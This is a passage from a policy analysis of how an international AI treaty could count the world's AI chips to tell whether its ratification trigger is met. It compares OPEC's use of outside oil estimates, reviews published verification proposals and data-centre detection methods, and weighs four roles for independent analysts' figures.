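Bias is more likely in the estimates of smuggling. They depend on guesses about how much of the trade becomes public, and a high total strengthens the case for stricter export controls. CNAS, whose model influenced the other estimates, recommended stronger measures against smuggling in the same study as its own estimate. Open Philanthropy once paid for outreach about a different CNAS report. None of this shows that CNAS exaggerated, and its median was lower than the later estimates, which is the opposite of what one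 would expect if it had.

Perceived bias can do harm even when the numbers are right. Suppose the average estimate puts the ratifiers at 81%, just above the 80% trigger, and China objects that every source is American. Nobody could show from the figures alone that China was wrong, because the normal error is larger than the one-point margin. The objection would be much less convincing if the average were 95%, so a wide margin protects against suspicion as well as measurement error.

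### What open data and code allow a distrustful state to check

The usual reply to a charge of bias is that anyone can check the work, since Epoch AI publishes much of its code. A Chinese official who thought its range of Blackwell prices was too high could enter a lower price and see the result without having to trust the group's donors. At $30,000 a chip, for example, the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025 would mean about 367,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's range of roughly 260,000 to 330,000.

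This reply is strong for American chips but weak for the chips in China. By Epoch AI's estimates, smuggled chips and the Huawei chips sold in 2025 together made up 64% of the compute in China at the end of that year. A reader can repeat the arithmetic for both but cannot confirm the most important inputs, which are the assumed detection rate and SemiAnalysis's figure for Huawei's output.

The Chinese government could check much of this itself by asking Huawei how many chips it makes, and would then know more about the error than the analysts do. But it would have no reason to publicise an error that helped it, so the corrections that reached the treaty body would mostly favour China. To counter this, the treaty could require any state that challenged an estimate to hand over its evidence, in confidence if necessary, for the whole category of chips, not just the disputed sale.

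Openness also makes an estimate easier for other states to defend, as it did in the WHO's dispute with India. SemiAnalysis could offer something similar without giving away its product by letting a small group of treaty experts inspect its model under a confidentiality agreement.

The analysts don't currently offer their work for this purpose. Epoch AI's *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services* states that its content is "solely for informational and educational purposes", and Epoch AI intends the chip-owner data mainly for researchers, policymakers and the public. A treaty body would need a contract that covered deadlines, corrections and liability, and would probably have to pay. Payment from the treaty's members would also make Epoch AI less dependent on one donor.

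### Comparison with OPEC's panel

OPEC's eight secondary sources come from only three countries. Four belong to American companies (Platts, IHS Markit, Energy Intelligence and ESAI), three are British (Argus, Wood Mackenzie and OilX), and Kpler has its headquarters in Belgium. None comes from an OPEC member or from Russia. All of them sell data or advice, and none depends on a single philanthropist.

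A list of Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and CSET would have a wider mix of business models, with one company and two non-profits. But all three are from the same country, and the two non-profits have the same main donor.

The larger difference is whether the analysts come from a country bound by the agreement. The United States is not a member of OPEC+, so an American firm that estimates Iraqi output comes from a country without a quota. Under an AI treaty, the United States would have the most compute and might be a party. Relying on American analysts would then be most like OPEC+ relying on a panel made up entirely of Saudi firms, which Iraq would be unlikely to accept.

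Russia and Iran have nevertheless tolerated monthly estimates from American companies, even while under American sanctions. They refused an American firm only when OPEC+ wanted to assess their capacity and base quotas on the result. China may also tolerate American counts of its chips only as long as they have no legal effect, so its current silence about them is poor evidence that it would accept them in a treaty.

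## What AI treaty proposals and verification studies ask of outside estimates

Under most published plans for verifying an AI treaty, companies or governments would declare their chips, and inspectors and intelligence agencies would then look for false or missing entries. OPEC, by contrast, publishes its members' self-reports but uses outside figures to judge whether they comply with their quotas.

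The difference arises partly because the plans are meant to catch a single forbidden training run, which might need only a few thousand chips, while a trigger depends on national totals in the millions.

### Declarations first, outside evidence second

Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). In their framework, organisations with thousands of AI chips would declare which chips they own and what they run on them. Verifiers would then check whether the declarations are correct and complete. A national count of chips needs only the ownership declarations, which are less sensitive because they contain no models or algorithms. They do reveal where data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other even the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

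Verifiers would look for undeclared chips by following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and by using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and open-source information as supplementary because they are too limited in scope or too easy to evade. Epoch AI's estimates rely heavily on such evidence.

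That judgement is reasonable for their purpose but does not apply to a trigger. A secret cluster of 5,000 H100s could be a serious breach in their framework but would make up only 0.025% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. Under these assumptions, nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but five years of serious effort would make it possible. Methods that need no cooperation, such as satellite imagery, reveal only the "broad shape" of a state's activity, such as how much it invests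 in compute. A country's total compute is part of that broad shape, so a treaty trigger based on that total would require less detailed outside evidence than a ban on certain computations.

The strictest published proposal is probably a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would allow only parties to the treaty to own chips that could lead to such a system without supervision. Monitoring would begin at clusters equivalent to just 16 H100s, so it would produce a nearly complete national count as a by-product. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that states report the location, specifications and unique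 identifier of every advanced AI chip to an international organisation. That would be the closest equivalent to the ship register that the IMO uses.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals, including these plans from Baker, Harack and MIRI, into categories. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellite surveillance. None of the categories covers counts by independent analysts.

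### How large a data centre a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten also looked at how much of the world's stock analysts had already found. Epoch AI had located the data centres that house about 15% of 20.2 million AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Its later figure of 46% refers to operating compute, not to chips sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips, about 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

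Satellite detection seems to become unreliable below about 10 MW, the power that 10,000 H100s need. That limit comes from a single test of an image classifier, which recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. A 10 MW site has cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on such a small building. The chillers of a 1 MW site look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container.

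These limits apply only if nobody is trying to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A country would need four facilities at the top of that range to change its share of a total of 20 million H100-equivalents by 2 percentage points.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied how American inspectors could use electricity data to find much smaller sites. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. Most businesses use far less power when they are closed, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out. A careful evader would put it behind the meter of a larger business, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, a 95% chance of finding at least one site would require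 around 30,000 inspections a year, similar to the number of workplace-safety inspections in the United States.

Evaders who use many sites are easier to catch. If inspectors choose businesses at random:

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − share of businesses inspected)^(number of hidden sites)

Suppose 100,000 businesses are large enough to hide a cluster and 100 of them do. Inspecting 3,000 businesses, or 3%, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden cluster. If only one business hides a cluster, inspectors would have to visit 95,000 for the same chance.

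Finding a site proves a breach but gives only a rough idea of its scale. If the 3,000 visits uncovered three clusters, the best estimate would be 100 nationwide, with a 90% interval of roughly 30 to 260. Inspectors would need to visit many more businesses to estimate the national total than to find one cluster.

Parshall's method also requires access to utilities' data and does not cover sites that generate their own power, which a government could build. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply that much.

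According to a reader's comment on *Plan A* by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, the group thinks China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% interval assumes that the United States carries out the group's plan competently. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, reports a matching estimate that the authorities could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

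Those figures are encouraging for a trigger, because an error of 1.4 percentage points is smaller than the current disagreement about smuggling. But they depend on the American and Chinese governments cooperating and being able to use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Analysts without those records had traced 78% of chips to an owner. The AI Futures Project also says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

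### Counting before the treaty binds anyone

Inspections and access to sales records depend on governments that have accepted a treaty. To tell whether a trigger has been met, the official has to know the ratifiers' share of the world's chips before the treaty binds anyone. The world total includes chips in countries that may never join, and those countries would have no duty to declare their chips or admit inspectors. Outside estimates are therefore most useful before the stronger methods are available.

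States could start some of the monitoring before a treaty enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but its organisation already operates most of its monitoring network. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, puts the full network at 337 facilities.

A chip registry could begin early too. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring production is feasible because so few companies make AI chips and their memory. Registering new chips at the factory would be much easier than finding old ones. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold each year, chips made after the registry opened would make up 60% of the stock after one year and 84% after two. The registry would need cooperation from the countries where the factories are, even those that had not ratified. Covering Huawei's chips, for which outside estimates are weakest,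 would require China's cooperation.

Satellite evidence has limited legal protection. In several arms-control treaties, governments promised not to interfere with each other's surveillance. All ten such promises in AMC Insights' dataset come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. An AI treaty with many members could include a similar promise, but it would not bind countries that stayed out.

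### How official data-centre reporting has worked so far

A government can declare its chips accurately only if it knows about them. Existing official surveys collect data on energy rather than chips, but they show how well companies respond when governments ask about their data centres.

The EU requires operators of larger data centres to report on their energy performance. About 770 data centres, 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Participation varied widely by country. According to the Green Web Foundation, no data centre in Czechia reported, and only about one in six in Ireland did. The foundation knew of no consequences for not reporting.

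Dutch data centres filed 104 reports in 2025, up from 80 a year earlier. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) compares this with three outside counts of data centres in the country: 184, 194 and 289. The response rate was therefore between 36% and 57%, although the outside lists may include sites too small to have to report. Many reports were also incomplete, and facilities with 48% of the reported floor space did not give their energy use.

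In the Dutch case, the outside lists showed a large gap in the official data, but their counts of data centres differed by more than 50%.

The main failure in the EU was missing reports, rather than suspicious figures like those Iraq's oil ministry once reported. Missing reports can distort a total more. Counting them as zero would have left out nearly two-thirds of the eligible EU sites, though probably a smaller share of capacity if large operators were more likely to report. The European Commission publishes the results in aggregate, so outsiders cannot compare an individual site's figures with satellite images or permits.

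The United States has not got as far. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, once one of OPEC's secondary sources, announced three voluntary pilot surveys of data centres, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA 2026), so even a full response might have covered only 196 sites. The announcement gives no response rate.

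The EIA planned to finish the pilots by the end of September 2026 and then develop a mandatory survey, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Its administrator wrote that a second round of pilots, in at least three more states, would also come before the survey. The questions cover power that companies generate on site, which would help fill the gap in Parshall's method. In spring 2026, the United States had most of the world's AI compute but was still testing how to ask its data centres about electricity.

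### Four ways to use the analysts' figures

A treaty could let outside estimates replace declarations, as OPEC does, or use them in a more limited way.

| Role of the outside estimate | Accuracy | Intrusiveness | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces declarations | Weak for smuggled chips and Huawei | Very low | High, because the list of analysts affects the result |
| Checks declarations and can open an inquiry | Better, if the inquiry produces evidence | Low until an inquiry begins | Moderate, with disputes over whom to investigate |
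| Fills in for a state that declares nothing | Worst where states are most secretive | Very low | Moderate, because states can choose to stay silent |
| Comes from a contracted assessor with access to national data | Probably best | High | High when states choose the assessor and adopt the results |

Baker and colleagues leave open which organisations should carry out verification. OPEC's disputes suggest some rules for appointing and removing analysts and for hearing appeals.

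**Analysts' figures replace declarations.** This is the only one of the four that works the same way for ratifiers and non-ratifiers, because it needs nobody's permission. States could name the analysts in an annex before they sign. They should be able to remove an analyst only at fixed dates and for a published reason that concerns the figures, and the removal should affect only later counts. OPEC's ministers faced no such limits when they dropped the IEA. A state that disputed its figure could send the analysts evidence within a set period and receive a published reply. It would have no veto, so the official would calculate the shares from the analysts' final figure.

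**Analysts' figures check declarations.** This is closest to what Baker and colleagues propose. It also resembles the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states declare about their nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools as possible models for AI. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so it already investigates based on outside information.

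A check of this kind can miss quite large misstatements. Epoch AI's smuggling interval puts China's stock between 1.49 million and 2.80 million H100-equivalents. If only a declaration outside that range led to an inquiry, China could declare 1.49 million without triggering one. That figure is 370,000 below the central estimate, a gap equal to 1.7% of the world total.

A narrower range would catch more false declarations but would also cast suspicion on more honest states. Even if the analysts' 90% intervals were perfectly calibrated, one honest declaration in ten would fall outside them. With 20 honest states, there would be about two needless inquiries in every round. Technical evidence alone can't settle how many are acceptable. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar choice in 1963, when they disagreed over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed. An article in War on the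 Rocks describes each side's number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

The treaty's technical staff could appoint and replace the analysts, because the analysts' figures would trigger an inquiry but not determine its outcome. The inquiry would also serve as the appeal. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers first ask for clarification, then investigate specific points, and then demand more intrusive checks. If a state refused to cooperate, the official could use the outside estimate instead of the state's declaration.

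When a state doesn't report, analysts' figures are used instead. OPEC+ planned something like this for Iran, which had declined an assessment. But a government can compare the analysts' figure with its own and choose not to report whenever the analysts' figure suits it better.

A treaty could reduce that advantage by choosing which end of the analysts' range to use. Suppose the ratifying states hold 16 million H100-equivalents, and the only other country with chips declares nothing. Analysts put its stock at 4 million, with a range of 3 million to 5 million. The ratifiers' share is:

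- 84.2% if the silent country has 3 million
- 80.0% if it has 4 million
- 76.2% if it has 5 million

With an 80% trigger, a country that wanted to block the treaty would benefit from a high estimate of its chips. Using the low end of the range for non-ratifiers that don't declare their chips would keep secrecy from helping such a country, but it would also make the treaty more likely to take effect too early. An independent official could choose the analysts from a list that states had agreed in advance. A country that objected to its estimate could appeal by declaring its chips and providing evidence.

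States could give an assessor access to national data, as OPEC+ tried when it hired DeGolyer and MacNaughton. An AI assessor might see manufacturers' sales records, customs files and data centres. That could settle the dispute over Huawei's output. It would help less with smuggled chips, because a government's files, like Malaysia's, leave out whatever the government doesn't know about. States would also have to expose company secrets and perhaps military sites.

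Choosing the assessor would be difficult. Baker and colleagues expect governments to trust a third party more readily than a rival, but one would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. For a count of chips, the United States and China could each reject a limited number of candidates and then appoint one for a fixed term, removable early only for misconduct. A second assessor could hear appeals by examining the same records. Its finding should be final, because otherwise a state could delay the result after seeing it, as Iraq did.

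A treaty could also combine these roles by having ratifying states declare their chips and accept checks, while analysts estimate other states' chips. But ratifiers that wanted the treaty to take effect would have a reason to overstate their holdings, so the checks would have to detect declarations that are too high as well as too low.

Whichever method it chose, the treaty would need short deadlines for appeals, because a count of chips goes out of date within months.
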